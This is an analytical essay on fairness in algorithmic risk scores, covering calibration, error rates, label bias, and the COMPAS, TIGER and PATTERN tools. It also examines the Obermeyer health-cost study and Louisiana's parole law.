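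This seems right for Filbert, who could change sections and keep his paper. It is less clear that a defendant could change race and keep the same file. A Black defendant who had been born white might have lived in another neighbourhood and had fewer arrests, which would be a good reason to prefer the other group. The argument therefore works best where group membership does not influence the facts the tool uses. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) also establishes conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, a standard from economics under which nobody would prefer someone else's treatment. Long's premise that nobody has such a preference may fail under those conditions.

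In Long's next argument, a government wants to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would mean giving cash to fewer Black defendants or to more low-risk white defendants. A supporter of equal error rates could answer that a false positive now benefits the person who receives the cash, so the people who can complain are those who qualify but are missed. In ProPublica's data, however, white defendants are missed more often, so equalising the false negative rates would again favour them. Some people would accept that result, but it shows that equal error rates do not reliably help the disadvantaged group.

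Long thinks equal false positive rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If 50 men and 100 women are known to be eligible for a trip and only 120 can go, a fair lottery gives each person a 20 percent chance of missing out. A judge cannot hold such a lottery among the defendants who would not reoffend, because nobody knows who they are.

Long concedes that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When many people in a community are detained needlessly, each further mistake may do more damage to the community than the last, which could justify a higher threshold for that community. This might lead to much the same policy as ProPublica's criterion, but the reason would be the damage rather than the unequal rates.

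### Why error rates depend on people far from the threshold

Room B's higher error rates are an example of what economists call infra-marginality. The marginal cases, the people close to the threshold, show whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone, but error rates also depend on all the people further away.

Suppose a court detains anyone with a risk of reoffending above 50 percent. One group has 100 defendants with a 60 percent risk and 100 with a 10 percent risk. The court detains the first hundred, including 40 who would not reoffend. Of the other hundred, 90 would not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 out of 130, or 31 percent. The police then start arresting people for trivial offences, which adds 100 defendants with a 1 percent risk to the group. The court releases them all, and the false positive rate falls to 40 out of 229, or 17 percent, even though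 the same 40 people are still detained needlessly.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a rewritten version of the 2018 paper, uses diabetes screening as an example. In its data, about 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent, they screen 81 percent of Asian patients and 69 percent of white patients, with false positive rates of 79 and 67 percent. Doctors could screen 75 percent of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lowering it to 1 percent for white patients. This would make both groups worse off, because an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk would miss a useful test and a white patient with a 1.2 percent risk would have one that is not worth the trouble. The paper proves that, for almost every set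 of risk distributions, the best threshold violates both independence and equal false positive rates.

Diabetes screening is a favourable case for this argument, because the person inconvenienced by a test is also the one who may benefit from it. In parole, a wrongly flagged prisoner loses months of freedom so that other people will be safer. Even if a threshold is best for society as a whole, it is not best for that prisoner, who can still ask why people like him bear more of the harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves treat decisions that affect third parties separately, since people may disagree about which policy is best.

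The argument also takes the spread of risk as given, but that spread depends partly on what the institution chooses to measure. Suppose the coins in room B varied as widely as those in room A, but someone had sorted them carelessly into two boxes and labelled every coin with the average for its box. The labels would still be calibrated, and the error rates in room B would still be high. People in room B could then complain that nobody had measured their coins properly. The bank in the redlining example treats its applicants the same way. Before dismissing a gap in error rates as infra-marginality, an auditor would need to check whether better information about one group was available.

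### Error rates as evidence

Hellman defends a modest use of error rates. She treats the ratio of a tool's false positive rate to its false negative rate as a sign of how the tool balances the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a probability of guilt above one half to convict Black defendants, everyone would recognise discrimination. The ratios look as if something similar happened with COMPAS.

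Hellman acknowledges that this appearance is misleading. The ratio depends on everyone in the group, not only on those about whom the evidence is equally strong, so it can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. In Hedden's rooms it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. An unequal ratio is therefore not unfair in itself, but Hellman thinks it gives institutions a reason to investigate. The records may be biased, or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. For example, victims of child abuse may be more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts past abuse against a prisoner makes him suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to him, even if its prediction is accurate.

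The objection to compounding injustice is persuasive, but the error ratio is a poor way to detect it. If equal numbers of people in two groups were abused as children, a tool could have equal ratios and still penalise every victim. The difference in base rates would also prompt the same investigation before anyone calculated an error rate. Hellman replies that error rates show how the difference affects people, which makes investigating it more important. She does not settle how much extra risk to the public a board should accept to avoid compounding an injustice. She suggests, however, that more accurate tools would reduce the problem, for example by counting unstable housing only for groups in which it predicts reoffending.

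A more direct argument for error rates concerns who is harmed by mistakes. Everyone gains if parole decisions prevent crime, while the people wrongly kept in prison are harmed, so it seems unfair for them to come mainly from one group. The false positive rate measures that burden imperfectly. In the earlier example, the trivial arrests lowered the rate without freeing anyone, whereas the number of needless detentions per 1,000 residents would have stayed the same. The rate also leaves out the benefits. Hellman cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who asks whether a policy's harms to a minority group outweigh what the group gains from it, including any crimes the policy prevents.

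### Separating predictions from decisions

Some philosophers try to reconcile the criteria instead of choosing between them. Fabian Beigang separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of allocations. On this view, a prediction should be accurate for every group, and an allocation should distribute benefits and burdens justly. A parole authority could therefore use calibrated scores and still set different thresholds for two groups to equalize their false positive rates.

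Hedden draws a similar distinction, using the example of a charge for driving into a crowded city. If the charge hurts poor drivers, the government can keep it and cut their income tax, so the charge doesn't have to solve both congestion and inequality. Likewise, a state could keep an accurate risk tool and correct injustice through criminal justice reform or reparations. Hedden admits that such measures may be politically impossible and that the people who design a tool usually have no power to introduce them.

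Separating the two questions clarifies the problem but does not remove it. If the authority sets a different threshold for each group, it keeps some people in prison at a level of risk at which it releases members of the other group. Whether that is fair is the same disagreement in another form. The separation also requires two steps, but Louisiana's parole law has only one, because a moderate score automatically rules out a hearing.

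Benjamin Eva proposes a criterion called base-rate tracking, under which the gap between the groups' average scores should equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Under this criterion, if 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B reoffend, their average scores should differ by 20 percentage points. A tool fails if it exaggerates or understates that difference. Hedden's coin predictor passes, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms, so his example gives no reason to reject the criterion. The criterion cannot conflict with calibration, because calibrated scores in any group average to that group's base rate.

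Base-rate tracking is a weak requirement, however. A tool could satisfy it even if it gave everyone in a group the same score, or ranked the people in each group in exactly the wrong order. Base-rate tracking might be necessary for fairness, but it doesn't specify how a fair tool should treat individuals. Hu argues that the reference class problem affects every attempt to derive fairness to individuals from statistics about groups, which would include base-rate tracking.

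### Asking what the decision does

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks looking for the right metric is a mistake. In a 2022 paper and the book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), Green argues for judging an algorithm by what it does in the world. Green calls the usual approach, which relies on technical measures such as accuracy and fairness scores, "algorithmic formalism".

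In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green traces this view to a summer project for the city of Memphis. Green's team built a model to predict which run-down properties needed investment. But the city had no money to repair or demolish them, and it lacked the staff to maintain the team's web platform, so the platform stopped working soon after the handover. Green's later research found that tools can do well on accuracy and fairness metrics and still fail because the people using them misunderstand the information or do not want it.

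These are good reasons to study what happens after a tool is in use, though the Memphis model failed because it had no effect, not because it was unfair. Green's approach has a clear advantage when a score's consequences change, because its error rates can stay the same. The consequences of TIGER scores changed in this way when Louisiana began using them to deny parole hearings.

However, judging a rule by its consequences still requires a choice between criteria. To find out whether Louisiana's rule harms Black prisoners more than white prisoners, a researcher would have to count the prisoners in each group who lost the chance of a hearing. The researcher could then divide each count by the number of all prisoners in that group, of those who would not have reoffended, or of those with a moderate or high score. The COMPAS dispute showed that the answer can depend on which total is used.

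## What if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased?

Separation, sufficiency and every other criterion with *Y* in its formula compare a tool's output with what people went on to do. Auditors rarely know what people did, so they rely on a label such as a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the person's conduct. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the term label bias for cases in which the records measure the outcome of interest only imperfectly. Errors that vary with group or place are more serious than random errors unrelated to anything in a person's file. Random errors do little harm because a model trained on the label still learns who is at higher risk.

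### Same conduct, different arrest rates

Imagine two groups of 1,000 people. In each, half the people have a 60 percent risk of reoffending and half have a 20 percent risk. The police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 75 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 50 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier 500: reoffend | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
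| Riskier 500: rearrested | 225 (45%) | 150 (30%) |
| Safer 500: reoffend | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Safer 500: rearrested | 75 (15%) | 50 (10%) |

A tool trained on arrests that can distinguish the groups by address gives scores of 45 and 15 percent in group A and 30 and 10 percent in group B. Every score matches the rearrest rate, so the tool is perfectly calibrated for rearrest. But the scores underestimate reoffending for everyone, especially in group B. With a threshold of 40 percent, the tool flags 500 people in group A and nobody in group B.

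Using rearrest as the label can also make an even-handed tool look biased. Suppose another tool flags the riskier half of each group, and its error rates and positive predictive values are the same in both groups when the outcome is reoffending. When the outcome is rearrest, 45 percent of its flags are correct in group A but only 30 percent in group B, and its false positive rates are 39 percent in group A and 44 percent in group B. An auditor with only arrest records would conclude that the tool is too harsh on group B. Correcting this apparent bias would probably mean flagging more people in group A, whom the police already arrest more often.

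For some offences, arrest rates for the same conduct differ by race. According to survey figures cited in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), Black people are about 12.5 percent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences. That implies nearly three times as many arrests per Black user as per non-Black user. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that many risk tools still count an arrest or conviction for any new crime, including drug crimes.

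### Health costs as a measure of health need

Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so it is hard to measure how much a biased label distorts a criminal risk score. Medicine allows a better test, because doctors can measure health separately from the label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial tool that picks patients for extra care. They had data on the tool's inputs and scores and on the patients' later costs and health. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper in a course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

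The programme gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large hospital. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward automatically, while one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

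The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Cost seems a reasonable label because sicker people usually need more care and the programme was partly meant to save money. The tool was close to calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

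The score was far from calibrated to health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The score could be calibrated to cost but not to health because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients were insured, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' perceptions could reduce the care that Black patients receive.

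They then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those above the 97th percentile when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model would serve a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients somewhat less well. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained on cost.

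The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which a hospital cannot know in advance, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. Even the new label may understate Black patients' needs, because patients usually have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

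Doctors' discretion made little difference to the share of Black patients who joined the programme, which was 19.2 percent. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2 percent.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available fact can distort its predictions when the recorded outcomes are biased. Developers commonly do this because they expect the model to give useless facts no weight. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but police arrest 75 percent of offenders in the first person's neighbourhood and 50 percent in the second's. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about six. If past offending predicts future offending,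 and neighbourhood itself has little effect on conduct, the first person is less likely to reoffend. But a model trained on arrests learns to treat a heavily policed address as a sign of higher risk, because people who live there are more likely to be arrested.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version for models in which the extra fact has a linear effect. Developers should leave a fact out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. Arrest records show how a fact relates to the label but not how it relates to the true outcome, so in a test on 25,918 felony arrests they had to simulate who reoffended. Leaving out location improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It made predictions worse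 when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

The hospital data already included health outcomes, so there was no need to simulate them. Researchers trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic copy of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients for enrolment. A hospital that can't replace a biased label such as cost may still be able to reduce the harm by leaving out some inputs.

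### Does race raise a COMPAS score?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that COMPAS has label bias and that race causes higher scores. They analysed 60,789 scores from ProPublica's data with three methods meant to isolate the effect of race. The first gives extra weight to under-represented kinds of people until Black people and everyone else have similar recorded characteristics. The second discards people who have no close match in the other group. The third, a causal forest, sorts people into many small sets with similar characteristics and compares scores within each set. Depending on the method, Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of comparable people who were not Black.

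The formula cannot be responding to race directly, because the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about it. Two people with identical answers and records get the same score. Any gap left after controlling for some facts must therefore come from other facts that the formula uses. The most important of these, the number of earlier arrests or convictions, seems to be missing here. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables has no such count. It does include birth year, sex, marital status and whether the person was in jail or on probation. All three methods can balance only the variables they are given, so their agreement does not make up for a missing one.

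Adding criminal history would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a criminal record measures. If records mostly reflect conduct, leaving them out makes differences in conduct look like an effect of race. If they mostly reflect policing, controlling for them hides part of the effect of race. As with counterfactual fairness, the data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

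Skeem and Lowenkamp took the other side in a 2016 study of a risk tool for federal probation. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, the study found that Black people had higher average scores, attributed 66 percent of the difference to criminal history, and concluded that bias was unlikely because criminal history is not a proxy for race. But whether that part of the difference is fair depends on how people acquired their records, which the 66 percent figure does not measure.

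Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that common AI models amplify the bias in their data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, and 2.66 times as likely to get a high prediction from a regression trained to predict those scores. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a model is trained to reproduce COMPAS scores, but doesn't show whether COMPAS amplifies bias in arrest data. Forcing predictions into two categories can easily exaggerate a gap. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another have high scores. A model that uses only group membership is most accurate when it predicts "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second.

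### Does a fairness constraint make predictions less accurate?

Critics say that forcing a tool to satisfy a fairness criterion makes it less accurate, so more people who will reoffend go free. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the apparent loss of accuracy may come from measuring accuracy against biased recorded outcomes.

The example with two groups shows that they could be right. Suppose a court can flag 500 people. If it flags the riskier half of group A, 300 of them reoffend and 225 are rearrested. If it must flag equal numbers from each group and takes 250 from the riskier half of each, 300 still reoffend but only about 188 are rearrested. The constraint therefore doesn't reduce public safety, although it appears to reduce accuracy when accuracy is measured by rearrests.

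Their own experiment is less encouraging. They trained models with and without constraints and compared the predictions with later arrests. The counts below follow from their published tables.

| | No constraint | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others flagged | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Rearrested people flagged | 210 of 441 | 20 of 441 |

The constrained model achieved nearly equal rates by flagging almost nobody. Racial bias in arrests might be a reason to flag fewer Black people, but it does not justify missing 95 percent of the people who were rearrested, whatever their race.

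A second constraint, which aimed at equal error rates, gave a better result. Compared with its own unconstrained baseline, the model made 39 wrong flags instead of 141 and missed 261 rearrested people instead of 151. Total errors rose only from 292 to 300, which supports the claim that a constraint need not reduce overall accuracy much, even when accuracy is measured by the arrest label. Whether fewer wrong flags justify more misses depends on how bad each kind of error is.

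None of these counts is specific to violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a constrained model could predict violent crime more accurately, but they do not measure this. Their argument holds only if arrests exaggerate Black people's share of violent crime by roughly as much as the constraint corrects. They acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

### Are arrests for violence a better label?

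Many researchers regard arrests for violence as less racially biased than other arrests, for reasons reviewed in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders, and police have less discretion over whether to arrest. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to the police also found that Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white offenders.

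Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
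| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, white offenders are more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Much of this gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89 percent of simple assault offenders were Black, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent of the offenders were Black, 54 percent did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate.

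If these rates are typical, rearrest for assault or robbery understates Black people's reoffending relative to white people's. A constraint that lowers Black people's scores would then make predictions of violence less accurate, contrary to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's claim. But the figures cover only crimes the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The estimated association between race and arrest also changed direction in some subsets of the data, so Fogliato and colleagues draw no conclusion about the causal effect of race on arrest.

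Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a review of many studies which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Both findings could be true if officers are quicker to arrest a Black suspect who has been identified, and if police are less likely to identify the suspect in places where more offenders are Black. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of crimes that Black and white people committed together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested.

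Arrests for violence are therefore probably a better label than drug arrests for comparing racial groups, but they are not neutral. They also distort comparisons unrelated to race. Police make an arrest in about a quarter of reported rapes and more than half of reported aggravated assaults, so a tool trained on arrests may underestimate the risk from people who commit rape.

### Outcomes nobody observes

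The outcome is missing for prisoners who stay in prison, applicants an insurer turns down and students a college rejects, a problem known as selective labels. These gaps can create a difference between groups even if every recorded outcome is correct.

Suppose 100 prisoners in each of two groups have identical files, and 40 in each group would reoffend if released. The board interviews them all and releases 50 from each group. In group A, the interviews help the board pick safer people, and 10 of the 50 reoffend. In group B, the interviews are uninformative, and 20 of the 50 reoffend. A tool trained on these records would estimate the risk for people with this file at 20 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. No analysis of the released prisoners alone can correct the underestimate for group A, because the records are consistent with anywhere from 10 to 60 of its 100 prisoners reoffending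 if all were released.

The error can also perpetuate itself. If the board uses the new scores and stops releasing people from group B, it will collect no further outcomes that could prove the scores wrong. Late release causes a milder form of the problem, because a defendant who spends one year of a two-year follow-up in jail has only one year in which to be arrested outside.

A related problem, sample bias, arises from using a tool on people unlike those in its records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which researchers developed on 452 Ohio defendants and jurisdictions across the country now use.

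The direct remedy for selective labels is to accept some people the tool would reject and record what happens. A college can do this at little risk by admitting some borderline students to a harder course, but a parole board would be risking other people's safety. If cases are assigned to officials at random, researchers can instead compare a lenient official with a strict one, because the additional people the lenient one releases show how borderline cases turn out. Researchers cannot use this method to learn about prisoners whom no official would release.

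### What better data could settle

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys of victims and drug users to estimate what share of crimes leads to an arrest in each group, then divides the number of arrests by that share to estimate the total number of crimes. In the invented example, this gives 300 / 0.75 = 400 reoffenders in group A and 200 / 0.5 = 400 in group B, which is correct. The method can adjust a group's base rate, but it can't identify which people without an arrest reoffended.

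Such estimates could show whether Black and white defendants in the COMPAS dispute actually reoffended at different rates. In the corrected Broward data, 43 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If the two groups reoffended equally often, Black reoffenders must have been about 1.4 times as likely to be arrested as white reoffenders. The national figures for drug offences suggest a larger ratio, while those for robbery and assault suggest a smaller one, so the answer depends partly on which offences led to the Broward arrests. If the true base rates were equal, a tool could in principle pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's.

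Some base rates would still differ with better data. Men commit more violence than women, and better police records would not change that. More accurate labels can even widen a gap. In the hospital study, Black patients cost 12 percent more on average than white patients but had 58 percent more chronic conditions. A hospital that switches from predicting cost to predicting health therefore faces a larger difference in base rates. Unless its predictions were perfect, it would still have to choose between a calibrated score and equal error rates.

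## Who is harmed when a risk score decides parole?

Louisiana and the US federal prison system both treat prisoners with a low risk score differently from everyone else. In Louisiana, prisoners without a low score cannot get parole. In federal prisons, they earn credits towards early release more slowly. The use of TIGER, the Louisiana tool, shows how much a wrong score can harm one person. Published error rates by race and sex for PATTERN, the federal tool, make it possible to count who would bear the errors under different definitions of fairness.

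### How a low score became a condition of parole

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant, after a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce prison populations. Its creators meant it for assigning prisoners to therapy and training, but the state has also used the scores in parole decisions since 2018. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article on the university's website, presents this use as a way to release more people. The previous tool had 13 questions and rated the vast majority of prisoners medium risk. As a result, according to the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, one of TIGER's creators, "almost no one got out". TIGER put most prisoners on the low-risk side, and students at an LSU legal clinic cited the scores when they argued for clients' release.

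The article credits TIGER with helping to cut the state's prison population by almost a quarter in three years. Laws passed in 2017 also made more prisoners eligible for release, and their effect is hard to separate from TIGER's. The article puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, compared with 62 percent for the old tool, but it doesn't define accuracy or give figures by race. Readers therefore can't tell whether TIGER more often flags people who wouldn't reoffend or misses people who would, or which groups its mistakes affect.

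TIGER's inputs include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Most of these can't change, and ProPublica reported that none reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to reform. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that counting work history makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier people. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black, more than double the Black share of the state's population. Errors spread evenly across prisoners would therefore fall mostly on Black prisoners, though the prison population's makeup doesn't prove that the scores are biased.

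The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) requires prisoners seeking parole to meet a full list of conditions, including a low-risk rating, and to win a unanimous vote. Previously, prisoners who met a list of conditions that included a low-risk rating needed only two votes out of three, while others generally needed a unanimous panel. The new law bars the board from granting parole to prisoners who don't meet the conditions, but it doesn't bar hearings, and it refers only to "a validated risk assessment instrument" without naming TIGER. The state still cancels hearings that can no longer succeed, and it cancelled at least 70 because of the score between August 1 and December 13, 2024.

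The list also includes job training or education, drug treatment where it applies, and three years without a major disciplinary offence. Prisoners therefore have to show signs of rehabilitation, but no amount of rehabilitation can make up for a moderate score. About 13,000 people have a moderate or high score.

Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, lost his eligibility for parole because of his TIGER risk score. He learned this from a letter two months before his hearing in September 2024, when he was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had kept a clean disciplinary record, learned a trade, signed up for drug treatment and attended anger management classes. But TIGER gives heavy weight to earlier parole violations, and Alexander had once broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. He was on that parole for a 1994 drug possession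 conviction.

Alonzo Allen, the truck driver whom the board paroled in 2021, had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. The state had revoked his parole twice before, and prison staff had written him up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But Allen's warden told the board that he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked whether the tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Allen's case shows the kind of evidence that the board can no longer use to tell apart two people with the same score, though his success doesn't prove that Alexander would also stay out of trouble.

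### How much of the fall in paroles comes from the score?

The board paroled 858 prisoners in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and 185 in the two years after, a fall of 78 percent. The score can't be the only cause. ProPublica found that hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and these figures imply that the share ending in parole also fell, from 48 to 26 percent.

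If only the number of hearings had changed, the board would have paroled 48 percent of 714 people, or about 343. Fewer hearings would then account for 515 of the 673 lost paroles, or 77 percent. If only the grant rate had changed, the board would have paroled 26 percent of 1,785 people, or about 463. Fewer hearings would then account for the other 278 lost paroles, or 41 percent. The share due to fewer hearings depends on how one divides the overlap, but it is probably between 41 and 77 percent.

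The score is also only one reason there were fewer hearings. The new law requires three years with a clean disciplinary record instead of one, and makes many prisoners wait longer to reapply. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says the 2017 laws had also created a temporary surge of eligible prisoners, which had passed. The 70 cancellations average about 16 a month, while the average number of hearings per month fell by about 45. But the 70 cancellations don't include prisoners who never got a hearing date because of the score, so the score's effect could be considerably larger.

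The unanimous vote and the new board members are more likely than the score to explain the lower grant rate. If anything, the score should have raised the rate, because it removed the applicants with the worst ratings. Landry appointed five of the seven members, and two of these voted for parole in only about 21 percent of cases. The board's chair, whom the previous governor first appointed, voted for it nearly twice as often. Abbott points out that people convicted of violent and sexual offences now make up more of the prison population, which makes cases more complex.

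The state gave two main reasons for the law. Its author, Senator Patrick McMath, said that unrealistic applications were delaying the most deserving ones, although the board was already hearing 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Landry said that released prisoners "come back into the system again and again". In the state's own figures, 22.2 percent of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those released at the end of their sentences. This suggests that the board was not simply releasing the prisoners most likely to return. It doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board chose whom to release and presumably chose safer people.

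Keeping someone in a state prison costs about $37,000 a year, compared with $2,200 for parole supervision. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034. TIGER is only part of that rollback. A separate law abolished parole for nearly all offences committed on or after August 1, 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024), so the score matters mainly for people who committed their offences before then. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that applying the score to them may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment retroactively.

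### What the federal tool counts

The First Step Act of 2018 required the federal prison system to score every prisoner's risk, which it does with a tool called PATTERN. Men and women each have their own two scales, one for any reoffending and one for violence. On the men's general scale, a prisoner under 26 gets 35 points for age and one over 60 gets none. A long criminal history adds up to 40 points, and completing 11 or more programmes takes off 12. The total puts him in one of four categories: minimum (5 points or fewer), low (6 to 39), medium (40 to 54) or high (55 or more).

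Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both scales. Over 24 such periods, or about two years, a prisoner earns 240 days at the lower rate and 360 at the higher. Prisoners rated medium or high must also petition the warden before any of their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

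The latest official validation of PATTERN, the federal risk assessment tool, is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It follows 35,136 men and 5,157 women for three years after their release in the year to September 2019. Reoffending means any new arrest, except for minor traffic offences, or a return to federal prison. PATTERN was not yet in use, so nobody stayed in prison because of a PATTERN score. The outcomes of people with high scores are therefore known too, which largely avoids the selective labels problem.

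The validation also tests whether including a prisoner's record in prison improves prediction. On the men's general scale, the AUC was 0.739 for the first score in prison and 0.775 for the last, which reflects later conduct and courses. The gain was largest for Black men, from 0.704 to 0.753. Ageing accounted for only about a third of the average fall in men's scores between the two assessments. TIGER's critics therefore seem to be right that a tool which ignores conduct in prison discards useful information. But prisoners can't always improve their records. GAO examined 16 people's files and found that 10 had spent more than two years on a waiting list for at least one programme.

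### PATTERN's errors by race and sex

In the table, a flag means a medium or high rating on the general scale. The table leaves out Native American and Asian women because there were too few of them to calculate reliable rates.

| Group | Reoffended | Flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 38% | 19% | 37% | 72% |
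| Black men | 50% | 59% | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 39% | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Native American men | 72% | 65% | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| Asian men | 28% | 26% | 12% | 37% | 67% |
| White women | 34% | 20% | 11% | 64% | 63% |
| Black women | 27% | 21% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 15% | 9% | 69% | 57% |

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN flagged Black men more than twice as often as white men, much as ProPublica found for COMPAS. PATTERN also fails the kind of calibration test that COMPAS roughly passed. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. Differences in overall reoffending rates can't justify the result for women, because Black women reoffended less often than white women but were flagged slightly more often.

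Calibration and false positive rates lead to opposite conclusions about Native American men. At the same score, they were 12.5 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white men, so by the standard of calibration the tool is too lenient on them. But their false positive rate is twice as high as white men's, which makes the tool look too harsh. Lowering their scores would reduce the gap in false positive rates but worsen the gap in calibration.

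PATTERN also fails to flag nearly two-thirds of the women who reoffend, but only 30 percent of the men, because few women score above the cutoff set for them. This is mostly good for women, who are rarely flagged wrongly. Women who score above their cutoff are somewhat less likely to reoffend than men who score above theirs (61 percent compared with 68 percent).

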